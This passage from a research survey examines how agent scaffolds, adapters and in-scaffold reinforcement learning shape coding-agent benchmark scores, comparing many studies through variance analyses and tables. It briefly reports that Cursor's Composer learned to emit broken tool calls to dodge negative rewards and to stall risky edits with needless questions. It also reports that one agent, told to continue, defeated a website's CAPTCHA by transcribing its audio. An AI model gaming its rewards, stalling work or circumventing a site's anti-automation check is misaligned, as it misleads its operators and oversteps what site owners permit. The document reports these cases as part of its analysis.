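Operators can also alter the network's computation without changing the context. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that software loads alongside the original ones. The common low-rank form replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 adds about 131,000 numbers to the original 16.8 million, less than 1%. An activation vector changes the network's intermediate results instead. On each call, software replaces the internal state $h$ at some layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a fixed vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Both methods change the next-token probabilities for the same context, and the operator can switch either one on for one customer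 or one type of task.

Developers can go further and retrain the weights on the agent's own use. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, does this with its Composer models. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor serves a version of the model to users, turns their responses into rewards and trains the model on them. Daily Dose of Data Science, an educational site, dates the announcement to March 2026 and says the signals include whether a user kept a suggested edit and whether the user sent a dissatisfied follow-up. A new version can come out as often as every five hours.

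According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a summary of Cursor's post, edits by Composer 1.5 survived 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to produce broken tool calls that escaped negative rewards, and to put off risky edits by asking needless questions. Both habits came from how the surrounding software scored sessions, not from the context. Frequent retraining also makes any study of the weights go out of date sooner, since the network a researcher examines may be several versions old within two days.

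### Training the model inside its scaffold

Most developers of coding agents no longer wait until the model is finished to add the scaffold. Cursor trained its first Composer model, in 2025, with access to its own agent's tools, including file editing, code search and the terminal. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, from September 2025, calls GPT-5-Codex "purpose-built" for the company's Codex products and recommends it only for coding tasks in Codex or similar environments. Anthropic tells developers that its formats for shell commands and file editing are "trained-in". It says it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with exactly these formats, and that Claude therefore calls tools that use them more reliably than equivalent tools a developer defines.

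Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the most detail. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, trained it further on code, then used reinforcement learning in simulated sessions with the same scaffold its customers use. This training moves one scaffold function, writing compaction summaries, from the rule $S$ of the context argument into the weights $\theta$. The model writes its own summaries, and the final reward for a session applies to every token the model produced, including those in the summaries. Training therefore makes summaries that led to successful repairs more probable and those that lost vital information less probable. Cursor reports that this consistently produced fewer errors than a separate compaction prompt and used far fewer tokens.

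Training in a scaffold also had side effects. The model sometimes began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal and ignore its other tools, and Cursor added rewards to discourage unwanted habits. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor said that some tools are hard to describe to a model in words, and that post-training can "bake in" the best way to use them. He thought Composer would work even without its prompt. If he is right, deleting the system prompt would be a poor test of how much the scaffold matters to a model trained this way, because many of the scaffold's instructions would already be in the weights.

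These are developers' accounts of products they sell. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic gains from training Claude inside Claude Code, but say their analysis can't demonstrate it. Controlled experiments with small models have had more mixed results.

Tang and colleagues tested which benefits of a scaffold enter a model's weights and which stay outside. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning and gave it two kinds of help: written hints that explained why a repair strategy applied without giving the answer, and new tools and automatic messages that made its work easier. With the scaffold otherwise unchanged, the model trained with hints averaged 38.3% on three benchmarks when tested without them, against 35.3% for ordinary training, so the benefit of the hints had passed into the weights. Hints that named the code to change raised success during training,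 but the model scored only 32.7% without them because it had less practice at finding the fault itself. The full method, with tools that changed during training, reached 44.9%. The model had learned to work with those tools but still needed them, since removing them after training lowered its score by up to 7.7 points.

Training a model in several scaffolds might avoid this dependence, and Kimi K3's developers varied the scaffold during training. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, tested the idea on Qwen3-8B. They recorded 5,543 runs in four scaffolds and trained the model on them, using two ways of comparing rewards. Average scores in those four scaffolds rose by 0.48 and 0.77 points over the starting model. In a fifth scaffold, not used in training, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The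 choice of scaffold had a much larger effect, with solve rates, averaged over model versions, of 2.14% in Aider and 9.27% in OpenHands.

This is a weak model on hard tasks, and it learned from recorded runs, so the result is little evidence of what Cursor or OpenAI can achieve with fresh runs on a much larger scale. Training through unmodified commercial-style scaffolds is also technically difficult, because they rewrite the history during a run. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had to record the model's raw output as the network produced it so that the learning algorithm could credit the right tokens.

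### A version of the context claim that holds

If the same network answers every call, the scaffold uses each output as sampled, and every action has the same effects, two scaffolds can affect an agent's behaviour differently only by supplying different contexts. When these conditions don't all hold, a scaffold can also discard outputs, compute results itself, block actions, call a different network or change the network's weights.

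Weight-level science still applies to several of these channels. Adapters and activation vectors produce a network that researchers can study like any other, provided they study the version that is running. Selection is also predictable, but a forecaster needs the spread of success rates across tasks, not just the average, and the checker's two error rates. For a mixture of models, the forecaster also needs the overlap between their failures. Iyengar estimated these quantities from small labelled trials and used them to forecast success at up to 8,192 attempts. With a simulated faulty checker, the average error was 1.9 points, against 7.6 for a power law fitted to the early results. The power law predicted better when a scaffold submitted the highest-scoring of several agent runs, with an error of 1.58 points against 3.28.

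Training inside a scaffold is partly predictable too. Cursor trained versions of a smaller Qwen model on different amounts of code, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. Each version's loss on Cursor's own code, the usual measure in scaling research, predicted its later reward as an agent. This result comes from only three versions, one training recipe and one company's tools.

Facts about a model's weights are least useful for predicting what a scaffold does through ordinary code. A forecaster can use them to predict how often a model will call a calculator and how often it will write the request correctly, but the calculator computes the answer, and the developer decides whether the agent has a calculator.

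## How much of a benchmark score comes from the scaffold

Several research teams have run the same models in more than one scaffold to measure how much the scaffold as a whole changes benchmark scores. Their estimates range from almost no effect to an effect several times larger than the model's. Most of the disagreement comes from which models and scaffolds each team chose and what it counted as the outcome.

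### Dividing a score into parts

Researchers usually divide up the variation in scores with an analysis of variance. They run every model $M$ in every scaffold $S$, repeat each pairing a few times, and write each score as

$$Y = \mu + \alpha_M + \beta_S + \gamma_{MS} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all scores, $\alpha_M$ is the difference between model $M$'s average and $\mu$, and $\beta_S$ is the same for scaffold $S$. The interaction effect $\gamma_{MS}$ is the part of a pairing's average that these three terms leave unexplained, which is nonzero when a scaffold suits some models better than others. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the variation between repeated runs of one pairing. The squares of the last four terms, summed over all runs, add up to the total variation, so each accounts for a percentage of it.

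Suppose three models score 30, 60 and 62 in one scaffold, and a second scaffold adds 10 points to each, giving 40, 70 and 72. The variance across models is 214 and the variance across scaffolds is 25, so the model accounts for 90% of the variation and the scaffold for 10%. Without the weakest model, the variance across models falls to 1 while the variance across scaffolds stays at 25. The scaffold's share rises to 96%, even though the second scaffold still adds 10 points. A share of variance therefore applies only to the set of models and scaffolds it was calculated from.

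*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) found the same thing with real data. It ran five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in five scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex. The agents did 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores from patient records, three times each. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and repeated runs for 18%.

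Wang and colleagues also compared the average variance across scaffolds with the model held fixed (HV, for harness variance) to the average variance across models with the scaffold held fixed (MV). In the toy example, HV/MV is 0.12 with three models and 25 with two. On questions about long patient histories, the ratio was 0.64 with all five of their models and 1.45 with three of them. They prove that the interaction adds the same amount to both averages, so the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the scaffold's own effect is larger than the model's.

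Much of the scaffold effect in this experiment came from whether a run ended with an answer. On the two kinds of task where the agent had to submit answers, answer rates differed between scaffolds by up to 54 points. Scores on the questions that every scaffold answered differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of ten comparisons. The models were of modest size, and the three with full results scored 16% or less on two of the four kinds of task, which left little room for a good scaffold to improve scores measurably.

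### The Binding Constraint Thesis

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, make the strongest claim for the scaffold's effect on scores. According to their Binding Constraint Thesis, on long tasks the scores of leading models with comparable capability often vary at least as much across scaffolds as across models. They don't apply the thesis to short tasks or to comparisons in which one model is far more capable than the others.

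In this argument, which comes from control theory, the scaffold is the controller of the whole system. Because the model has access only to its context, recovering from a failed command, keeping the relevant facts in context and catching errors early all depend on the scaffold. By this reasoning, a better model makes fewer mistakes, but what happens after a mistake doesn't improve with the model.

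They tested the thesis on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds of their own design. The minimal one passed on the full history and had no retries and no checking. The middle one compressed the history and retried failed tool calls. The full one added self-checks at each step, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state. These are the percentages of tasks solved, averaged over two runs:

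| Model | Minimal scaffold | Middle scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

HV averaged 18.48 and MV averaged 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. The scaffold accounts for about 88% of the variance among the nine averages in the table, the model for 3%, and the interaction between them for the rest.

The gain of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal scaffold to the full one is large and held in both runs. The ratio of 7.8 is due in large part to the study's design. Zhang and colleagues picked these models because their scores on a coding leaderboard were nearly equal (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), so MV was likely to be small, as it is for the models scoring 60 and 62 in the toy example. They also included a deliberately bare scaffold, and without it the ratio falls to about 3.3.

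They count six cases in which a change of scaffold reversed the order of two models. Two of the six depend on Kimi K2.6's lead over GPT-5.4 in the middle scaffold, which is half a point, or one run in 200.

The paper acknowledges that "comparable" has no agreed definition and that scaffolds affect the leaderboard it used to establish that models are comparable. It also says its thesis would be refuted if MV were larger than HV when comparable models were each tested with every one of several scaffolds on long tasks.

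Vats and Golev (2026) ran a small grid of this kind in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They tested two recent coding models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. The same model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between any two scaffolds, and the two models differed by 4 to 10 points within a scaffold. The six pass rates give an HV/MV of 0.69. With only 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

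### Wider ranges of models

The largest comparison, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. The models ranged in strength from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran both in Terminus-2, a scaffold that accepts any company's models, and in its own maker's product (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). With three attempts per task, the computing cost more than $300,000.

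About three quarters of the variance in scores came from some benchmarks being harder than others, so Shi and colleagues fitted a regression that gives each benchmark its own baseline and estimates an effect for each model and each scaffold. On a scale where a perfect score is 1, the model effects spanned 0.451, which is 5.2 times the 0.087 spanned by the scaffold effects.

The ratio of 5.2 is partly an artefact, because the range of eight model effects tends to be wider than the range of four scaffold effects even when their underlying spread is the same (about 1.4 times wider if the effects are normally distributed). Three of the four scaffolds ran only one company's models, so they can be compared with each other only through Terminus-2. The two ranges also leave out any interaction between model and scaffold. These weaknesses make the ratio imprecise, but they are unlikely to make the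 scaffold range the larger one, given how far apart the models were.

In the same data, a single general capability factor explains most of the differences among the 16 combinations of model and scaffold across the 54 benchmarks, so a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on most. Scaffolds add a second, smaller factor.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller share for the scaffold. It tested three open-weight models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) in three scaffolds on 642 repair tasks. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line. The task explained 31.7% of the variance in outcomes, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29% and the interaction of model and scaffold 0.36%. The remaining 65% was run-to-run variation within tasks.

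These percentages are so low because Dan and colleagues divided up the variance of single outcomes, each either solved or failed. Kimi K3 scored 8.5 points higher than Inkling on average, which is small beside the 100-point difference between solving and failing a single task. Wang and colleagues divided up the variance of averages over many tasks, in which most of the task-by-task chance variation cancels out. If the task and chance variation are set aside in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 figures, the model accounts for 80% of the remaining variance, the scaffold for 9% and the interaction between them for 11%, which is much closer to the medical results.

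The benchmark was also nearly too easy for two of the three models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved between 95.6% and 97.7% of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could have added only a few points. A worse scaffold could still lower scores. Inkling, the third model, solved 91.6% in OpenCode and 84.1% in Pi, another open-source scaffold. Each combination of model and scaffold had only one counted attempt per task, and in 13 trials the scaffold's version of a programming tool conflicted with the grader's and crashed the grader.

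Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models, from the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The next table gives the results of the five coding and general-agent studies in the same unit. The spreads are calculated from each study's published scores, except for the figures of Shi and colleagues, which are the two ranges from their regression.

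| Study | Models | Scaffolds per model | Points between best and worst model, same scaffold | Points between best and worst scaffold, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3, chosen for similar scores | 3 | 2.5–5 | 8.5–13 |
| Vats and Golev | 2 | 3 | 4–10 | 2–8 |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 6–13 | 1–8 |
| Shi and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 45 | 9 |
| Liu and Han | 7 | 3 | 51–60 | 4–14 |

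In these five studies, changing the scaffold usually moved the score by 1 to 14 points (last column), while the gap between models ranged from 2.5 to 60 points and varied with the models the researchers chose. Whether the scaffold "matters more than the model" therefore depends mostly on which models a study compares.

### Comparing a change of scaffold with a rerun

Even the figures in the last column probably overstate the scaffold's effect, because an agent rarely gets the same score twice. As a baseline, Liu and Han reran combinations of model and scaffold without changing them. On the 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%.

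They then ran four of the models on another 445 tasks. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across those models (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2), although Claude Code sends far more instructions and tool descriptions with every call. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds on the same model, the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points. But OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one model, and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks with another.

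In small experiments, researchers can easily mistake variation between reruns for a scaffold effect. According to Liu and Han, a comparison on 45 tasks detects a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while 445 tasks are enough to detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an example with 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o's score varied by up to 26.7 points across four scaffolds, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score went from 73.3% to 86.7% when all the tasks were rerun in the same scaffold. Each task was worth 6.7 points, so the two runs differed by two tasks.

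A scaffold can also score poorly because it is badly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% through a minimal adapter and 73.4% through a full one. Internet access can distort comparisons too. In Liu and Han's early runs, 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub, so they discarded those runs and cut the network connection. Otherwise, a scaffold with better web search might have looked better at programming.

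### Effects on cost

The scaffold often has a large effect on how many tokens an agent uses per solved task. Vats and Golev totalled the tokens used by each combination of model and scaffold, including those used on failed tasks, and divided by the number of tasks solved. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the Goose scaffold used about 28,000 tokens per solved task, and OpenCode used 1.15 million, about 40 times as many. The gap was similar with the other model. Changing the model within a scaffold changed the figure by a factor of 1.0 to 1.3.

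The exact factor of 40 is somewhat doubtful. Goose's figure works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for an agent that resends its history on each call. Goose reports a single total through the test software, whereas the totals for the other two scaffolds include tokens the provider had cached. Vats and Golev think the ratio is robust to this difference, but they also list differences in token accounting among the likely reasons for the gap.

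Scaffolds differ less in price than in token use, because providers charge less for cached text. Liu and Han priced each type of token separately at the vendor's rates and found that, for some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times as much. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the scaffold's effect on token use also depended on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three scaffolds.

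Cost also explains why Gundlach and colleagues at MIT reached the opposite conclusion from Shi and colleagues. They analysed data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking that records agents' accuracy and cost. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, they converted it to log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, a scale on which the step from 94% to 95% is almost five times as large as the step from 50% to 51%.

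Their first regression used only the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, and explained about half the variation in this quantity (adjusted $R^2$ = 0.519). Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the fit more than adding the identity of the model. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch cuts the price by as much as roughly two years of this decline.

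This regression estimates what improves accuracy at a given cost. More capable models usually cost more per token, so a regression that already includes cost probably attributes part of their advantage to price. That leaves less for the choice of model to explain, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that models matter more for accuracy alone. The authors call the work a first pass, and Claude Opus analysed the data under their guidance.

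### Scaffolds built for one benchmark

The scaffolds on HAL also differ from those in the other studies. HAL typically runs a model in one general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the benchmark, and the two scores can be far apart. Zhang and colleagues cite HAL results on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in the general scaffold, and o4-mini's two scores differed by nearly 48 points. SWE-agent is built only for writing code, whereas the general scaffold is also used for browsing the web and answering questions.

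Liu and Han found smaller differences, which is unsurprising because they compared finished products that all aim at the same kind of work. Gundlach and colleagues note that their results are all relative to HAL's general scaffold. If that baseline had been unable to call tools, many specialised scaffolds would have looked far better still. They also warn that specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. Most of these scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the leaderboard cannot show whether they would do well on others.

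*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a larger set of HAL data, with 54 models (counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model), 13 scaffolds and almost 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks. It modelled whether each run succeeded, without adjusting for cost. The probability that success varies more between models than between scaffolds was about 50%, effectively a tie. Together with the regression above, this suggests that the scaffold's larger effect on HAL depends on adjusting for cost.

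A scaffold can have a small average effect on scores and still change which tasks an agent solves. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that the set of tasks solved depends more on the scaffold than on the model. Two scaffolds may reach about the same total by solving different tasks. Safety measurements show a similar pattern. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the scaffold's average effect was negligible, and its interaction with the benchmark explained about three times as much variance.

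They mainly examine whether a leaderboard can rank models reliably. They measure this with a reliability coefficient, which is 1 if the ranking would be the same under any comparable tasks and scaffolds and near 0 if it mostly reflects the particular tasks and scaffolds used. On all nine benchmarks, the coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99 for combinations of model and scaffold, but it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone.

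More tasks help less than one might expect. Let $\sigma_M^2$ be the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, $\sigma_{MS}^2$ the variance of the interaction, and $n_S$ the number of scaffolds in which each model ran. However many tasks of the same kind the organisers add, reliability cannot exceed

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MS}^2 / n_S}$$

If the interaction variance is half the model variance, the reliability of the model ranking can't exceed 0.80 with two scaffolds or 0.89 with four. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing for which HAL had data from two scaffolds, unlimited tasks would raise the estimated reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are very uncertain because they come from only two scaffolds. Still, someone who wants to know which model is best at browsing would probably learn more from running the existing 300 tasks in a third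 scaffold than from writing more tasks.

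## Why one scaffold helps one model and hinders another

If interaction effects were small, a forecaster would need only two lists, one of model scores and one of scaffold bonuses. The forecast for model $M$ in scaffold $S$ would be $M$'s score in some reference scaffold $S_0$, plus whatever $S$ did for a reference model $M_0$:

$$\hat Y(M,S) = Y(M,S_0) + \big[\,Y(M_0,S) - Y(M_0,S_0)\,\big]$$

This formula fails badly on results in *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 hard command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4. In the OpenHands scaffold, Claude solved 36 tasks and GPT solved 31. In Pi, a lean scaffold with four tools, Claude solved only 19, 17 fewer than in OpenHands. With Claude as the reference model, the formula predicts that GPT will solve 31 − 17 = 14 tasks in Pi, but GPT solved 38.

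Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands might disappear in a rerun. The formula's 24-task error is much harder to explain by chance, because the error would have a standard deviation of only about 8 tasks even if every outcome were a coin flip.

Some interactions between scaffold and model are easier to forecast. Suppose a scaffold raises a weak model from 50% to 60% and a strong one from 90% to 93%. The gains differ by seven points, but both multiply the odds of success by about 1.5, so a forecaster who adds log odds would predict both correctly. Changing the scale, as from percentages to log odds, doesn't help when a scaffold raises one model's score and lowers another's.

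### The GAIA experiment

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, set out to measure interactions and registered the hypotheses before collecting data. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that call for web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The experiment used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with five models and three scaffolds:

- ReAct, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls.
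- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the same model writes a plan, carries it out and judges the answer. If it rejects the answer, it revises the plan.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

With three attempts per question, 6,255 runs were planned, and 5,907 of them finished without an error. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, excluding 314 runs that ended because of a software defect.

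| Model | Level 1: ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Level 2: ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 23.4 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 83.6 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
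| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Starace predicted that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more between its best and worst scaffold on Level 1. Haiku's gap was 25 points. The largest gap in the experiment was 28 points, for Opus on Level 2.

Another prediction was that the strongest models would show smaller gaps. A test on the log-odds scale confirmed that scaffold effects differ between models (p < 0.0001), but the pattern didn't match the prediction. On Level 1, the gaps did shrink with model strength, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2 they were 26, 22 and 28, so the strongest Claude model had the largest gap. Starace suggests that a poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard. Alternatively, strong models may have had too little room for improvement on Level 1. The data aren't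 enough to tell which explanation is right.

Starace also expected Planner-Actor-Rater to beat ReAct on Level 2. It did for the three Claude models, by 19 to 28 points. The gains for Gemini and GPT-5.5, 6 and 2 points, could be due to chance. Starace's last prediction was that planning first would help most on questions with attached documents. It failed, though only 16 questions had attached documents.

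The ReAct scaffold also had different tools. It kept the default set, which had an interactive web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. Opus's 28-point gap therefore reflects the tools as well as the structure of the loop. The other two scaffolds shared one set of tools, and which of them scored higher still depended on the model. On Level 2, planner-then-executor scored 26 points below Planner-Actor-Rater with Haiku and 11 points above it with Gemini, and both differences are clearly larger than chance would explain. For the other three models, the two scaffolds scored within 5 points of each other.

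The software defect arose when Anthropic's web tool returned an error code that Anthropic's programming library could not read. All 314 affected runs were Claude runs in the two planning scaffolds. Counting these runs as failures reduces Opus's gap on Level 2 from 28 points to 14. Leaving them out may make the planning scaffolds look better than they are, because the defect occurred after the software had removed old web results from the context, which happens in long runs. If long runs tend to be on hard questions, the true gap probably lies between the two figures.

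Starace turned off the models' reasoning mode to save money, contrary to the study's registered plan. A written plan may help a model less if it already reasons at length before acting, so the benefits of planning may not carry over to the way people normally run these models, with reasoning on.

### When a new scaffold changes the ranking

In the Level 2 columns, a different model comes first in each scaffold: GPT-5.5 in ReAct, Opus in Planner-Actor-Rater (only if the defective runs are left out) and Gemini in planner-then-executor. But Sonnet is always fourth and Haiku always last, and the rank correlation between any two scaffolds is 0.7. This helps to reconcile reports of reversals with a study by Ndzomga, cited by Starace, of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which rankings stayed stable across scaffolds while forecasts of absolute scores got worse. A scaffold can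 easily reorder models of similar strength, but it can reorder models that are far apart only if it helps or hinders one much more than the other.

Interactions that large do occur. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SciWorkBench*, tested agents on 98 data-analysis tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Four of their models ran in both Claude Code and Codex, and none of the four came from the maker of either scaffold. These are the mean scores out of 100:

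| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 47.0 | 32.9 | +14.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 40.8 | +6.6 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.0 | 37.6 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1 | 37.6 | −15.5 |

The choice of scaffold barely changed the four models' average score, which was 37.1 in Claude Code and 37.2 in Codex, but it changed their ranking. GLM-5.3-Flash nearly matched the best of the four in Claude Code but came last in Codex. The rank correlation between the two scaffolds was 0.4.

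An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol inside Codex graded the answers against rubrics written by experts, without being told which model had produced them. If it favoured work done in Codex, that would probably shift all four differences in the same direction, leaving the 30-point gap between GLM's difference and Gemini's largely intact. Each model also did better in the same scaffold across biology, chemistry and materials, and physics, except Seed2.1 Pro, which did better in Claude Code on the physics tasks.

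The evidence from τ-bench's customer-service tasks is weaker. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* compares three models in the benchmark's four scaffolds, which use structured tool calls, structured tool calls with worked examples (few-shot), actions written as plain text (act), and written reasoning before each action (react). GPT-4o scored 26.7 points lower with react (40.0%) than with structured calls (66.7%). It tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for first place in act and came last in react.

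React was the worst scaffold for all three models, so most of GPT-4o's drop was not an interaction between model and scaffold. Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 each scored 20 points lower with react than with structured calls. Subtracting the same 20 points from GPT-4o's structured-call score gives a forecast of 46.7% with react, which differs from its actual score by one task out of 15. Sonnet's score changed by two tasks between identical runs, so a rerun could easily undo the reordering.

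A study of banking agents is also inconclusive. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) measured how often four models followed conduct rules in five scaffolds, with 156 cases for each combination of model and scaffold. Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant model when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) but the least compliant when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). The test for an interaction between model and scaffold gave p = 0.07, and the confidence intervals of models with adjacent ranks overlap.

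### Product scaffolds against METR's own

If models do best in the scaffolds their developers build for them, METR's time horizon estimates would be too low, because METR usually runs models in ReAct or in its own scaffold, Triframe. Before each action, Triframe calls the model once for strategic advice, several times in parallel to propose actions, and several more times to compare the proposals. It then executes the action with the highest rating.

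In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, both running Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe, both running GPT-5. Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of bootstrap samples (random resamples of METR's results), about what one would expect if the two scaffolds were equally good. Codex had the longer horizon in 14.5%, which suggests it was somewhat worse than Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant. These results don't show that either product is better than the scaffold it was compared with. They also don't prove that the scaffolds are equal, because the percentages don't measure how large a difference could have gone undetected.

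Preliminary measurements reported in a footnote suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe. Starace found almost the reverse, with Claude models gaining from a scaffold with several roles and GPT-5.5 gaining little. The scaffolds, tasks and model versions all differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume that Claude models will benefit from several roles in other scaffolds.

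In the transcripts METR read, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run with a short report to a user, offering for example to save its changes to the code repository, although no user was present. METR thinks the model may not have recognised that it was in an automated test, and that running without any dialogue may have differed from the conditions it was trained in. Both products are mostly used with a person checking in, which may explain why they have no clear advantage when nobody does.

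Li and colleagues describe a case in which the result depended on how the scaffold responded to such a message. In all three scaffolds they compared, GPT-6 Astra reached a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out of a website, and asked the user to complete it. Two of the scaffolds ended the run there, and the agent scored 0. The third, openJiuwen, automatically sent the message "Continue working on the original task" twice. The model then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the CAPTCHA's audio version, passed the test and scored 1. The operator of a real agent might well prefer that it stop at the CAPTCHA, as it did in the runs that scored 0.

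### How well the explanations hold up

**Familiarity with prompts and tools.** Developers train some models inside their own scaffolds, so a model may do worse elsewhere because the prompts and tool formats are new to it. The most direct evidence comes from Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, as cited by Liu and Han. Models fine-tuned on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while models without this training varied far less. Li and colleagues report that another project, Polar, trained one model by reinforcement learning in several scaffolds. The model gained 22.6 points in Codex but only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the scaffold made by its own developer, possibly because it had little left to learn about Qwen Code.

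Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because a model doesn't always do best with its developer's own scaffold. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra didn't get its highest score with Codex on any of three benchmarks, and Claude Opus 5 got its highest with Claude Code on two. Anthropic says that it trains Claude on the formats of Claude Code's file-editing tools and command line. But Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools in one test of Opus 5 and the command line in another, and each time this strong model's score on 45 hard tasks stayed within one task of the unmodified runs.

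METR's test of GPT-5 in Codex gives only limited evidence about whether familiarity with a scaffold helps a model, because OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5-Codex, for that scaffold. METR finds it plausible that GPT-5-Codex would use Codex much better, but doubts that its time horizon would be more than twice as long.

Developers can also tune a scaffold to suit a particular model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who proposed the Binding Constraint Thesis, cite a result from LangChain, which makes software for building agents. A scaffold that LangChain had tuned around one model scored lower with another.

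Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct because it plans and delegates more. METR tested this by raising Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time-horizon estimate barely changed.

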